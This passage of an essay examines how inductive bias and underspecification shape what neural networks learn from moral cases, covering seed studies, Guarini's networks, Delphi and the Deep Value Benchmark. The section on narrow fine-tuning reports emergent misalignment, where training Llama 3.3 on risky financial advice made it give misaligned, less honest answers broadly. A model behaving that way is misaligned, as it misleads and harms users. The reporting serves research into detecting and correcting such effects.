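| Broken promise coded 2 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.8, wrong | 0.2, permissible |
| Harm coded 2 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, permissible | 0.8, wrong |
| Starting from 0.6 and −0.2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, wrong | 0.1, permissible |
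| Starting from −0.2 and 0.6 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, permissible | 0.9, wrong |
| Extra input for "both" | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, permissible | 0.33, permissible |
| Extra input for "either" | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67, wrong | 0.67, wrong |

Every model in the table fits the record without error. The data never changed, but the verdict did.

The optimizer also affects the son's score. A method that adjusted the promise weight until no error remained, and only then adjusted the harm weight, would end with a promise weight of 1 and a harm weight of 0, and the son's score would be 1. If it adjusted the harm weight first, his score would be 0. The order of the cases makes no difference in this example because all the wrong acts have the same two numbers.

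Starting weights can be random, or they can come from earlier training. Suppose the programmer first trains the network on a case from another record, in which someone broke a promise, hurt nobody and did wrong. The weights end at 1 and 0. These already fit the promise record, so training on it changes nothing, and the network's output is that the son did wrong. One could fairly object that the earlier case is simply more data. Whether it counts as data or bias depends on the stage of training in question, and the son's case is new relative to the promise record but not to both records together. The same ambiguity affects any chatbot, since nearly everything it brings to a late stage of training came from data at an earlier one.

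### Networks that differ only in a random seed

Real networks have far more weights. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested in several fields whether realistic amounts of data leave less to chance. They begin with an epidemic model nearly as simple as the two-weight network. Its two unknowns are the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and the number of days they stay infectious.

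Early in an outbreak, the data determine only how fast infections grow, which in the model is the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the infectious period. A transmission rate of 0.2 a day with ten infectious days gives growth of 0.1 a day, and so does a rate of 0.6 with two infectious days. But the model predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value from which the program began its search, and that two forecasts could fit the early data equally well but have peaks orders of magnitude apart.

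They then trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The copies had the same architecture, data and training procedure, and differed only in the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, such as the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the distorted ones.

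On average, two copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs. They disagreed on 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar kinds of objects in unusual settings and positions. For ordinary photographs of the same kinds of objects, the figure was about 25%. Part of this increase is probably due to difficulty, because the copies got only 26% of ObjectNet right and two copies can be wrong in different ways. Copies of a larger network that had first trained on another huge image collection disagreed on 6% of ordinary photographs and 25% of ObjectNet, so the scale and the earlier training seem to have reduced the problem without removing it.

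The results for language were similar. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, a language model, from different seeds, and then made 20 versions of each by training it further to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models were about equally good at this, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's. The researchers then compared how closely each model matched "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some models and only 0.3 in others. The training task had not determined how much a model relied on gender, and the seed made a large difference.

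Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found that the choice of seed makes little difference to a network's overall quality when the test images resemble the training images. Jordan trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small images of ten kinds of things. The runs averaged 94.42% correct, and the best and worst were 1.4 points apart. But the quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, so their advantage was almost entirely luck with particular images.

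The seed could, however, affect whether a single image was labeled correctly. One test image received the right label in 36% of runs and another in 61%. Jordan also found that when the test images differed in kind from the training images, some runs really were better than others. So on familiar material the seed settles some hard cases without making the network better or worse overall, while on unfamiliar material it can also affect its overall performance. The son's case is closer to the unfamiliar material, because promise-breaking and harm always occur together in the record.

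A seed usually fixes both the starting weights and the order of the training data. Jordan reviews several studies of which matters more, and their results conflict. In one, changing a single bit in the starting weights produced as much variation as choosing a new seed. Jordan reproduced this result, although it depended on how long training lasted.

### Architecture, encoding and earlier training

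Seeds are the easiest source of bias to study because a researcher can change them and leave everything else alone. To study the architecture, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021), in *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, used a design much like the example of the green circle that could be a dax or a fep. They divided the CIFAR-10 images into two groups and added an artificial pattern to each image, in an extra layer alongside its red, green and blue values. Both the picture and the pattern indicated the group, so a network could rely on either or both. The pattern was much simpler to use, because a single straight boundary could separate the groups by pattern, while separating them by picture required a far more complicated boundary.

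A fully connected network, in which every node feeds into every node of the next layer, always relied on the pattern. Two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, used the pattern alone when it varied in a direction to which their architecture was already sensitive before training. When the architecture was less sensitive to the direction, they used the pictures alone, even though this made them less accurate.

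The pattern was equally informative in every version, and only its form changed, just as when a promise is coded as 2. Because the pattern was artificial, the experiment can't show how often such switches happen with ordinary data, but it does show that architecture and encoding interact. An encoding that has no effect in one architecture may be decisive in another.

Teney and colleagues define the degree of underspecification as the proportion of all models an architecture can express that fit both the training data and the held-out data but make different predictions on an unfamiliar kind of data. Nobody could check every possible model, so they trained several at once and penalized them for responding to the same input features. They suggest that the number of models that still learn the task could indicate how underspecified it is, but they leave a proper test of that measure to later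 work.

One of their datasets consisted of collages of four tiles, which showed a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. During training, all four tiles always indicated the same label. In each of four test sets, only one tile still indicated the label. A network trained in the ordinary way was right 99.8% of the time when that tile was the handwritten digit, and about 50% of the time, which is chance, when it was any other tile. The network had learned to use only a few pixels of the digit.

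With eight models and the penalty, followed by some further training, the best model for each of the other tiles reached 91% for house numbers, 81% for clothing and 67% for vehicles. These are close to the results of training directly on each tile. So the data and the architecture had allowed the other solutions, but ordinary training had never found them. But the researchers had to use labeled examples from the new conditions to pick out the best models, because the original data gave them no reason to prefer one tile to another.

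Earlier training can affect which of these solutions a network finds. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained networks to tell whether two objects in an image were the same or different. Networks that started from random weights and trained on squiggly outlines did no better than chance on new squiggles. Networks that had first learned to match images with captions scored close to 100%. The best of these was a transformer, the type of architecture behind most chatbots. It learned the same-different task only from squiggles but averaged 97.8% on handwritten characters, colored shapes and photographs of objects.

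The direction of training also mattered. When the same transformer was trained on photographs instead, it was perfect on new photographs but at chance on squiggles, probably because photographs let a network compare colors and textures, which the squiggles lack. Even the successful set-up depended partly on the seed, since one of its five runs did much worse on unfamiliar objects.

### Whether networks lean toward simple answers

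These experiments show that a bias can settle a network's answer, but they don't explain why the answer is so often right. Statisticians used to explain successful learning mainly by limits on what a learner could learn. If a learner can choose among only a few rules, and one of them fits a great many examples, the fit is unlikely to be a coincidence. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) describe in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* how a 2017 experiment undermined this explanation for neural networks. The experimenters replaced the labels in a standard image collection with random ones, and ordinary networks still learned them almost perfectly. This showed that the networks had very few limits on what they could learn, yet the same networks did well on new images when trained with the real labels.

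Many researchers now think that networks tend toward simple solutions. For linear models with at least as many weights as examples, gradient descent starting from zero provably ends at the perfect fit with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares. In the promise example, that sum is 0.5 for the weights 0.5 and 0.5, but 0.82 for 0.9 and 0.1. Researchers call this kind of bias implicit because the procedure contains no explicit instruction to favor small weights.

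Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that this is not peculiar to neural networks. One example is a curve built from many powers of *x*, with a penalty that increases with the power. The curve could bend to fit almost anything, but if the data lie on a straight line, the penalty leads to a straight line. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias because it favors some solutions without ruling any out. In a set of simple tests, such a curve did at least as well as both a rigid curve and a flexible one without the penalty, whatever the amount of data.

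Wilson also appeals to a mathematical guarantee. If errors are measured as shares between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on past cases + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

where *n* is the number of past cases and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the trained model, given its architecture. If *K* is 10,000, there are a million past cases and δ is 1%, the last term is about 0.06, so the model should do at most six percentage points worse on new cases than on past ones. For a record of 20 moral cases and a rule of only 10 bits, the term is about 0.54, which is too large to be useful.

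More moral cases of the same kind would not solve this problem for the son, because the guarantee concerns average error on cases that arise in the same way as the past ones. If the process that produced the promise record never separates promise-breaking from harm, a model could be wrong about every case like the son's without raising that average.

Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a more general objection. The older theory had a theorem connecting a small set of candidate rules with reliable learning, but they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual solution. They argue that the word "simplicity" has obscured this gap. Guarantees like Wilson's are informative only if the models that fit the data also have short descriptions, which is an assumption about the problem. Simplicity also depends on the encoding. In the promise example, the smallest weights produce a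 tie under one encoding and a verdict against the son under another, so telling the programmer to choose the simplest rule would not help.

The two sides disagree more about what would explain a network's success than about the mathematics. Wilson's account seems enough to show that a very flexible learner can generalize, but it doesn't show that a particular inductive bias will suit a particular subject.

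Recent evidence suggests that this varies. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that deep transformers typically learn the effects of small combinations of features before those of larger ones, but says this simplicity bias is not yet fully explained. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) examines how the bias's role differs between kinds of image task. Sterkenburg and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Teney and co-authors, which argues that the bias is not useful everywhere. The same group traces it to a standard network component that works almost ideally for classifying images but less well for data in tables.

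Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several explanations of why a bias toward simplicity succeeds where it does. They doubt that the world is simple in general, but they also consider that the way people collect and organize data may leave simple patterns for a network to find. This seems especially plausible for a record of moral cases. Whoever compiled the record chose to include whether a promise was broken and whether anyone was hurt, but not the color of the promiser's coat, and so made part of the judgment about what matters before training began.

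Whether simplicity is a good guide to the remaining cases depends on what morality is like. If a few short principles cover most of it, a learner that favors simple rules has a reasonable chance of finding them. If Dancy is right about reasons, the same bias will lead to mistakes wherever context changes how a feature counts. For example, a network trained only on cases where pleasure counts in an act's favor would have a simple rule that fits them all, and it would also count a sadist's pleasure in favor of cruelty.

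## Neural networks trained on moral cases

Dancy has looked to neural networks for support in answering the argument that nobody could learn "right" without a pattern. Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, calls that inference unsound. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, describes Dancy's appeal to networks as the hypothesis that a network could extend what it has learned to new cases without any general moral principles. A network does follow rules in one sense, since a formula determines how training changes each weight. But Guarini accepts that these rules have no moral content, so they don't count against Dancy.

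Paul Churchland, a philosopher who draws heavily on neuroscience, has a fuller account along these lines. In *Rules*, he likens moral knowledge to the skill of an athlete, a pianist or a chess master. He thinks no creature could search a vast stock of rules, find the relevant ones and apply them in time to act. One of his examples is a network that recognizes emotions in faces. An image on an artificial retina passes through about a third of a million connections at once and produces a pattern representing an emotion such as happiness. If moral perception works like this, a person recognizes cruelty through connections that experience has adjusted. This would give McDowell's talk of perception a possible mechanism, but it doesn't explain why the adjusted connections lead from past cases to one verdict on a new case rather than another.

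### Jack, Jill and the violinist

Guarini (2006), a philosopher who builds network models, tested Dancy's suggestion in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* by training a small network on short cases about killing. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, reports that Guarini used 22 training cases, including one he labeled permissible, in which Jack kills Jill and innocent lives are saved. The network did relatively well on 38 other cases.

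Wallach adds that such a network might acquire a bias for or against one sex unless the training cases show Jack and Jill doing exactly the same things. Suppose that in every training case, Jack kills for money and Jill kills to save lives. "Whatever Jack does is wrong" would then fit the cases as well as a rule about motives, though most people would dismiss the rule about Jack at once. Guarini usually prevented this problem himself by including both the Jack and Jill versions of a case.

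He concluded that a network might manage nontrivial classification of this kind, but that reclassification, which means changing a verdict already given, was more of a problem. McDowell's judge reclassifies a case when someone describes it better. Wallach also reports that the network couldn't derive a principle or give a rationale for its verdicts.

By 2013, Guarini had a network of 57 nodes: eight for input, 24 hidden nodes between input and output, 24 that store a copy of the hidden nodes' last state, and one for output. It receives a case one phrase at a time. For "Jill kills Jack to make money", the numbers for Jill come first, then those for killing, and so on. At each step, the hidden nodes combine the new phrase with the stored copy, so that by the end they represent the whole case. This loop makes the network recurrent. An output of 1 means "permissible" and −1 means "impermissible".

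In every case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. Most cases add one or more of six motives and eight consequences. Killing to make money and letting someone die out of revenge are both impermissible. If Jill kills Jack to defend herself and the innocent, and this saves many innocent lives, her act is permissible. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. It learned much better when it gave a verdict after each phrase than when it gave one only at the end, and some networks could not learn the cases at all without these running verdicts.

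Some of the cases are based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In it, you wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson argued that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman may end a pregnancy that resulted from rape. Some people agree that you may disconnect yourself but deny that the woman may end her pregnancy, because they regard disconnecting yourself as letting someone die and abortion as killing.

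Guarini trained the network on these people's verdicts that letting someone die was permissible when it freed the agent from an imposed burden, but killing someone for the same result was not. The training set had only four cases of each kind. The network then classified all 66 test cases, 33 of each kind, in line with the training cases. These test cases were fairly easy, however, because they used the same small stock of phrases.

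### The distances between cases

Guarini also wanted to know which cases the network had come to treat as similar. Each case produces a pattern of activity across the 24 hidden nodes, so one can think of the case as a point in 24-dimensional space. The training did not specify which cases were alike, so the distances between the points were a by-product of learning the verdicts. Guarini compares this with children, who recognize similarities even though adults don't tell them in much detail which things are alike.

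He inspected the space with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. He drew each case as a cone whose position, size, tilt and colors could represent 14 of these directions. The direction of greatest variation separated the permissible cases from the impermissible ones. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents generally moved a case toward the impermissible end of this direction, while self-defense, relief from extreme suffering and freedom from an imposed burden moved it toward the permissible end.

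The network classified one case as impermissible, in line with its training, but the case was unexpectedly closer to the permissible group than to the impermissible one. In this case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy.

"Closer" here means closer in Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how spread out a group is. In one dimension, it is the distance from the group's average divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a case lies at 3, the permissible group has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and the impermissible group has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The case is 1.5 standard deviations from the permissible average and 4 from the impermissible one, so it counts as closer to the permissible group, even though it is 3 units from the permissible average and only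 2 from the impermissible one.

Guarini attributes the mismatch to the network's two sets of weights. The freedom outweighs the killing in the weights between the input and the hidden nodes, which determine where a case lies in the space, but the killing outweighs the freedom in the weights between the hidden nodes and the output, which determine the verdict. He thinks something like this might happen in people who oppose abortion in cases of rape and are surprised by the force of Thomson's example. Their sense of which cases are alike would already have conflicted with their verdicts.

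### Whether the network had learned principles

Guarini argues that the best description of this space uses contributory principles, which he calls standards. He tested the features separately and together:

| Case | Network's output |
|---|---|
| Jill kills Jack | impermissible |
| Jill does something unknown to Jack, and this frees her from an imposed burden | permissible |
| Jill kills Jack, and this frees her from an imposed burden | impermissible |
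| Jill allows Jack to die, and this frees her from an imposed burden | permissible |

He represented the unknown act with a set of numbers that had never appeared in training. The natural reading is that killing counts against an act, freedom from a burden counts in its favor, and killing outweighs freedom when a case has both.

The standards he has in mind are weak because they fix whether a feature counts for or against an act, but not how much it counts. Killing, for example, would count against an act both in a bank robbery and in a war of self-defense. But planning may make the robber's killings worse, while careful planning in the war may make killing less bad by keeping it under control.

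A holist could say instead that killing-to-gain-freedom works as a whole, and that its parts contribute nothing separately. Guarini replies that this wouldn't explain why the case lies so near the permissible ones, or why adding a particular feature moves cases in a regular direction. He also argues that a learner that treated every case as an indivisible whole would only be a lookup table, because it could carry nothing over from old cases to new ones.

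Dancy's holism is more moderate. He allows a feature to have a default direction, which the context can cancel or reverse. Guarini's paper *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* questions whether Dancy's approach can explain why similarity between cases comes in degrees. Guarini later illustrated the problem with a case in which a large man is stuck in the only exit of a cave, and many people trapped inside will die unless they get out. In one version they have to kill him, in another wound him gravely, and in a third only ask him to make an effort. The killing seems more like the wounding than like the request. That would be hard to explain if saving so many lives cancelled whatever counts against killing. But Dancy can accept this difference in similarity, since he holds only that a context can cancel a reason, not that it does so whenever a lot is at stake.

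The network itself is weak evidence against Dancy. Guarini chose the verdicts, so the space shows how the network learned to represent his labels, not what morality is like. A network trained on cases in which killing always counts against an act is very unlikely to represent killing in any other way. A harder test would include features that count for an act in some cases and against it in others, as pleasure counts against an act when it is sadistic. The training method may also have contributed to the result, because requiring a verdict after each phrase rewards a network for letting each phrase push the verdict one way or the other. Guarini says it would not be surprising if more complex systems behaved differently.

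He also admits that the network starts with the features it is supposed to use. The cases "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewey" have no phrase in common, so the network has no obvious basis for grouping them. A person may see that both violate someone's autonomy. Learning the concept of autonomy can suddenly change which cases look alike to someone, whereas the network would need further training. The programmer had already done much of the work of picking out the fact that matters, which McDowell's judge has to do.

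### Prototypes in place of rules

Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, uses Churchland's account to defend particularism. On this account, the patterns of brain activity that fall under a moral concept resemble one another, but no single feature is common to all of them. They are organized around prototypes, which are sets of central features that typical members of a category more or less share. A person recognizes a new case by its resemblance to a prototype, so she doesn't need an exact rule.

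Jackson, Pettit and Smith can reply, as they did about games, that a list of alternative features is itself something the cases have in common. Tsu thinks this misdescribes prototypes, because the most typical members have all the central features and other members may lack some. He adds that a list of alternatives can't account for degrees of typicality. Two acts may satisfy the list although one is a much more typical example of cruelty than the other. The prototype account can explain this difference by how closely each act resembles the most typical one.

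Tsu also doubts that anyone could list all the features that might matter. The color of a man's shoelaces matters if he has promised his girlfriend to wear yellow ones on their date. It matters that today is Tuesday if the funeral of a friend who died saving his life is today. A generalist will say that the promise matters, not the shoelaces. Tsu answers that someone who never saw the shoelaces as mattering could hardly be serious about the promise. Whoever is right, Guarini's network has no input for shoelace color or the day of the week, so neither could affect its output.

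Tsu accepts a limited role for rules. Andy Clark, another philosopher interested in neural networks, argues that people need rules that summarize their past judgments in order to solve moral problems together. Tsu thinks stories and particular considerations can often do this instead, but he agrees that summary rules help in emergencies, when there is no time to deliberate. He thinks these rules record what people saw in past cases but don't determine what they will see in the next one.

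Tsu's prototypes and Guarini's contributory standards are more alike than they first appear. If having more of a prototype's central features makes a case resemble it more, then each of those features always counts in the same direction, much as a contributory standard does. It is still disputed whether a regularity that nobody states or consults counts as a principle. Guarini suggests that a moral space might have strong general tendencies with too many exceptions to list in ordinary language, in which case the truth would lie somewhere between particularism and generalism. This seems to describe the possibilities better than either label alone. On both accounts, the learner judges a new case using a measure of similarity that it acquired without being taught it directly.

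### From Delphi to current language models

Language models take ordinary sentences as input, so a programmer doesn't have to choose the features in advance. Delphi was an early attempt to use this for moral verdicts. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, describe training it on 1.7 million judgments, mainly from educated white Americans. On new cases, Delphi matched people's verdicts 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

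Delphi's answers could also be erratic. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Can a Machine Learn Morality?* describes how the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked it about killing one person to save others. Delphi approved of the killing if it saved 100 people but not if it saved 101.

Perhaps Delphi's most informative result is that it reached 86.9% with only a thousandth of its training examples. It had already been trained on general text and common-sense questions, which presumably supplied most of what it needed to group moral cases as people do. That earlier training involves so much text that researchers have to find out by experiment what inductive bias it produced.

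### When a value and a surface feature come apart

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes such an experiment, which has the same structure as the promise record. The researchers show a language model a series of choices one user has made between two AI tools. The user might always prefer a tool that avoids harm and adapts to its users over one that corrects its past errors and never changes its behavior. Here, avoiding harm is the value and adaptability is the surface feature. The researchers then swap the surface features, so that one tool avoids harm but never changes its behavior, while the other corrects its past errors and adapts to its users. The model has to predict which tool the user would choose.

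The earlier choices fit a user who cares about avoiding harm. They fit a user who likes adaptable tools equally well.

The researchers took six of their values from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties, including justice, fidelity and not harming others. Five more, such as tradition and security, came from Schwartz's theory of basic human values. For the surface features, they had a language model propose pairs such as formal and informal address, and kept 20 that people rated as shallow, neutral and widely applicable. They combined values and features in 400 ways across eight settings, including healthcare, finance and education. Each prompt contained 5, 20 or 40 past choices followed by one test question. They put the resulting 12,000 questions to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

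The models had to learn the user's preferences in context, meaning from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. On average, they followed the value in 30% of the tests. Guessing would score 50%, and every model did significantly worse.

More examples didn't help, as one would expect when every additional example fits both interpretations. The average was 31% with the fewest examples and 30% with 20 or 40. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall, and any two models gave the same answer about 74% of the time, which suggests that the leaning is widespread.

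The models followed some values more often than others. They followed tradition 51% of the time and universalism, a concern for the welfare of everyone, 42% of the time. Fidelity, the duty that includes keeping promises, was one of the two values they followed least.

Ashkinaze and colleagues then tried two other prompts. One had the models reason step by step before answering, and the other told them explicitly to generalize the underlying value. The table gives the share of answers that followed the value:

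| Model | Original prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |
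| All models | 30% | 25% | 33% |

Reasoning lowered performance, apparently because it often mentioned the surface features and so made them more prominent. The explicit instruction raised the average a little, but no model reached 50%.

The models had to predict what a user would choose, not judge what anyone ought to choose, so the results are not enough to conclude that the models have bad moral judgment. Someone who has watched a colleague pick the informal tool 40 times could reasonably expect her to pick an informal one again, whatever her values are. The researchers say that the value is not always the reasonable basis for a prediction. They also describe the perfect match between value and surface feature as a worst case, since the two rarely match so closely outside an experiment.

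The comparison with people is also incomplete. When the researchers told participants which value a user preferred, the participants predicted the matching choice 91% of the time. When they told participants which combinations of value and feature the two options contained, the participants matched them correctly 98% of the time. These checks show that the options expressed the values, but not what people would have predicted from the user's past choices alone, which were all the models had.

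The results with the explicit instruction are stronger evidence of a real weakness, because the instruction makes clear that the value is what counts and the models still followed it only a third of the time. They did much better in separate checks where the researchers told them which values the options expressed, so their difficulty seems to be working out which value explains a series of choices. This is close to what McDowell's judge must do in seeing which fact is salient.

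Ashkinaze and colleagues say their results can be viewed as a test of the inductive biases that models have learned from their training data. On that view, these nine models were biased toward the surface feature. None of the models is more recent than April 2025, so newer ones may have different biases. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if developers trained a model on such choices instead of putting them in a prompt.

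### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

Developers fine-tune a model by continuing its training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples, which changes its weights. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on tasks unrelated to code, according to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

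This is underspecification again. Suppose every example in a fine-tuning set answers a question about money with reckless advice. A model that gives reckless advice about money and good advice about everything else fits the set perfectly, but so does one that gives harmful answers to all sorts of questions, because the set covers only money.

*Activation Steering* reports an experiment of this kind with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Fine-tuning the model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its average alignment score from 98.7 to 45.2. Its score on a separate test of honesty also fell, from 56.3% to 46.2%. The change was broad, but more than half of the answers were still not misaligned, so the fine-tuned model matches neither the purely narrow generalization nor the purely broad one.

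The researchers then tried to undo the damage by pushing the fine-tuned model's internal activity along a direction that they had found to correspond to honesty in the original model. Two versions of this method reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 24.2% and 20.8%, and raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above its original level. Because a direction taken from the original model still worked, the researchers concluded that fine-tuning had not moved it. The model had apparently kept an internal distinction between honest and dishonest answers, even though its behavior had changed.

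This seems to be the opposite of the Deep Value Benchmark's result, where models followed a surface feature and ignored the value behind it. In this experiment, the model generalized well beyond the surface feature, which was the topic of money. The experiments differ in too many ways to show why their results differ. The Deep Value Benchmark used prompts and had models predict somebody else's choices, while this experiment changed the model's weights and looked at its own answers. But together they count against the claim that language models always generalize by superficial likeness.

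Why training should favor the broad change is less clear. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation in the training process, the original model and the data. For one narrow fine-tuning task, they varied the learning schedule to see whether training could reach a solution that fitted the examples equally well but did less damage elsewhere. They found no strong example. Such a solution may still exist, since ordinary training also missed the other solutions in the experiment with four-tile collages.

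The effect of narrow fine-tuning also depended partly on how the original model represented each question. Emergent misalignment is uneven, so a model may answer some questions much worse than others. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity as it processed the test questions before fine-tuning, and could predict from this activity how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward.

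Their comparison of internal activity before and after fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. Fine-tuning shifted activity on the training prompts and on the test questions in similar directions, with moderate to high overlap. One would expect this if the network already represented the two sets of questions as alike in some respect that the narrow training affected.

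## The bias of a learner and the verdict of what it has learned

When researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 on risky financial data, whatever made the damage spread beyond finance acted during training, before the fine-tuned model answered the test questions. Training and answering are also separate stages for the network with two weights. Training replaces its starting weights, and the network then computes the son's score from the final weights and the two numbers that describe his case.

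An inductive bias helps to select a function during learning, and the trained model then uses that function to answer cases. A person exercises practical judgment on a particular case, so her judgment is closer to the model's answer than to its inductive bias. The bias corresponds to whatever shaped her as a judge, including her innate endowment, upbringing and sense of which cases are alike.

A person's sense of which cases are alike is partly a bias she brings to learning and partly something she has learned. Guarini's network learned the distances between cases in training, then used them to classify new cases. A person also learns which cases are alike and then judges by what she has learned. Only the part of that sense she had before meeting a given set of cases can bias what she learns from them.

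### Two versions of the analogy

Someone who compares networks with human judges and counts the bias itself as the machine's judgment would have to show that a bias can take account of the particular case. That looks hopeless for ordinary training, because the bias comes first and settles all the open cases together. The same starting weights lead the network to condemn the son and to excuse anyone who hurts somebody without breaking a promise, and the details of those cases influenced neither result.

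She might mean instead that the trained model corresponds to the judge, and the bias to the judge's nature and upbringing. She would then need evidence that the model's answers depend on the features that matter, as McDowell's conditions require. She would also need evidence that something leads human learners to one generalization rather than another when both fit the cases they learned from, because otherwise the bias would have no human counterpart.

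On this version, a critic can't conclude that trained models don't respond to reasons just because biases don't. She needs separate evidence about the models.

### How people infer the scope of a rule

The legal scholar John Mikhail argues that children know more about moral rules than anyone teaches them. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, describe the evidence for this view. People draw fine distinctions about the duty to rescue, unreasonable risks, and intended versus merely foreseen harm, but parents rarely explain these distinctions. Their moral instruction to young children consists mostly of things like "no!" and "don't!", yet three-year-olds already have a subtle understanding of rules. Mikhail concludes that much of this knowledge must be innate, as followers of the linguist Noam Chomsky had concluded about grammar. Philosophers call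 this an argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and it starts from the same sparse teaching that impressed McDowell.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, reply that children could learn a lot through general statistical reasoning. They appeal to the "size principle", which May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains with a game. A friend has dice with six to ten sides, picks one at random, rolls it 12 times and never gets more than 5. Any of the dice could produce this result, but the chance is about 11% for the six-sided die and 0.02% for the ten-sided one. The evidence therefore favors the six-sided die over the ten-sided one by about 460 to 1.

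Moral rules can nest in a similar way. One rule forbids breaking promises, and a broader one also forbids letting other people break theirs. If adults had the broader rule in mind, a child would expect them to complain sometimes about people who stood by while others broke promises. If they complain only about those who break promises, the narrow rule explains the complaints better.

The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes how Nichols and his colleagues tested this. Participants saw examples in which somebody's action caused a certain outcome and broke a rule. They extended the rule to other actions and outcomes, but not to people who failed to prevent an outcome. Participants applied the rule to such omissions only when the examples included some.

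An act-based rule forbids causing an outcome but not allowing it to happen. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, note that participants had inferred an act-based rule from a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome. The size principle can't explain much of this, because one example is weak evidence, just as a single low roll favors a six-sided die over a ten-sided one by less than 2 to 1. The participants presumably expected act-based rules before they saw the example.

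This expectation might be innate, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people acquire it as an "overhypothesis", a generalization about what kind of generalization to expect. Someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found only one color in each will draw one marble from a new bag and expect the rest to match. Similarly, someone who has learned many rules, most of them act-based, will expect the next one to be act-based.

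Three studies tested this. In one, participants first learned either three act-based rules or three rules that also prohibited allowing an outcome. The second group was more likely to think that a new rule prohibited allowing an outcome. In another study, learning three such rules had more effect than learning one. In the last, people who had seen examples of laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

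So a few earlier rules can change how people generalize from the next one, much as earlier training changed what the two-weight network did with the promise record. This is evidence against the bias being a fixed reflex, but it doesn't show that children acquire the bias from experience, since experience could also revise an innate expectation.

Gaus and Nichols, in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, found something similar for acts that the learned rules didn't cover. People who had learned prohibitions tended to infer that anything not forbidden was allowed, while people who had learned permissions tended to infer that anything not permitted was forbidden.

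People may also need a bias just to understand what happened in a case. In *Presumed Innocent?*, Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) ask how observers work out what someone intended when her action had several effects. They propose that people start by presuming she intended the good effect and not the bad one, and drop that presumption if the evidence goes against it.

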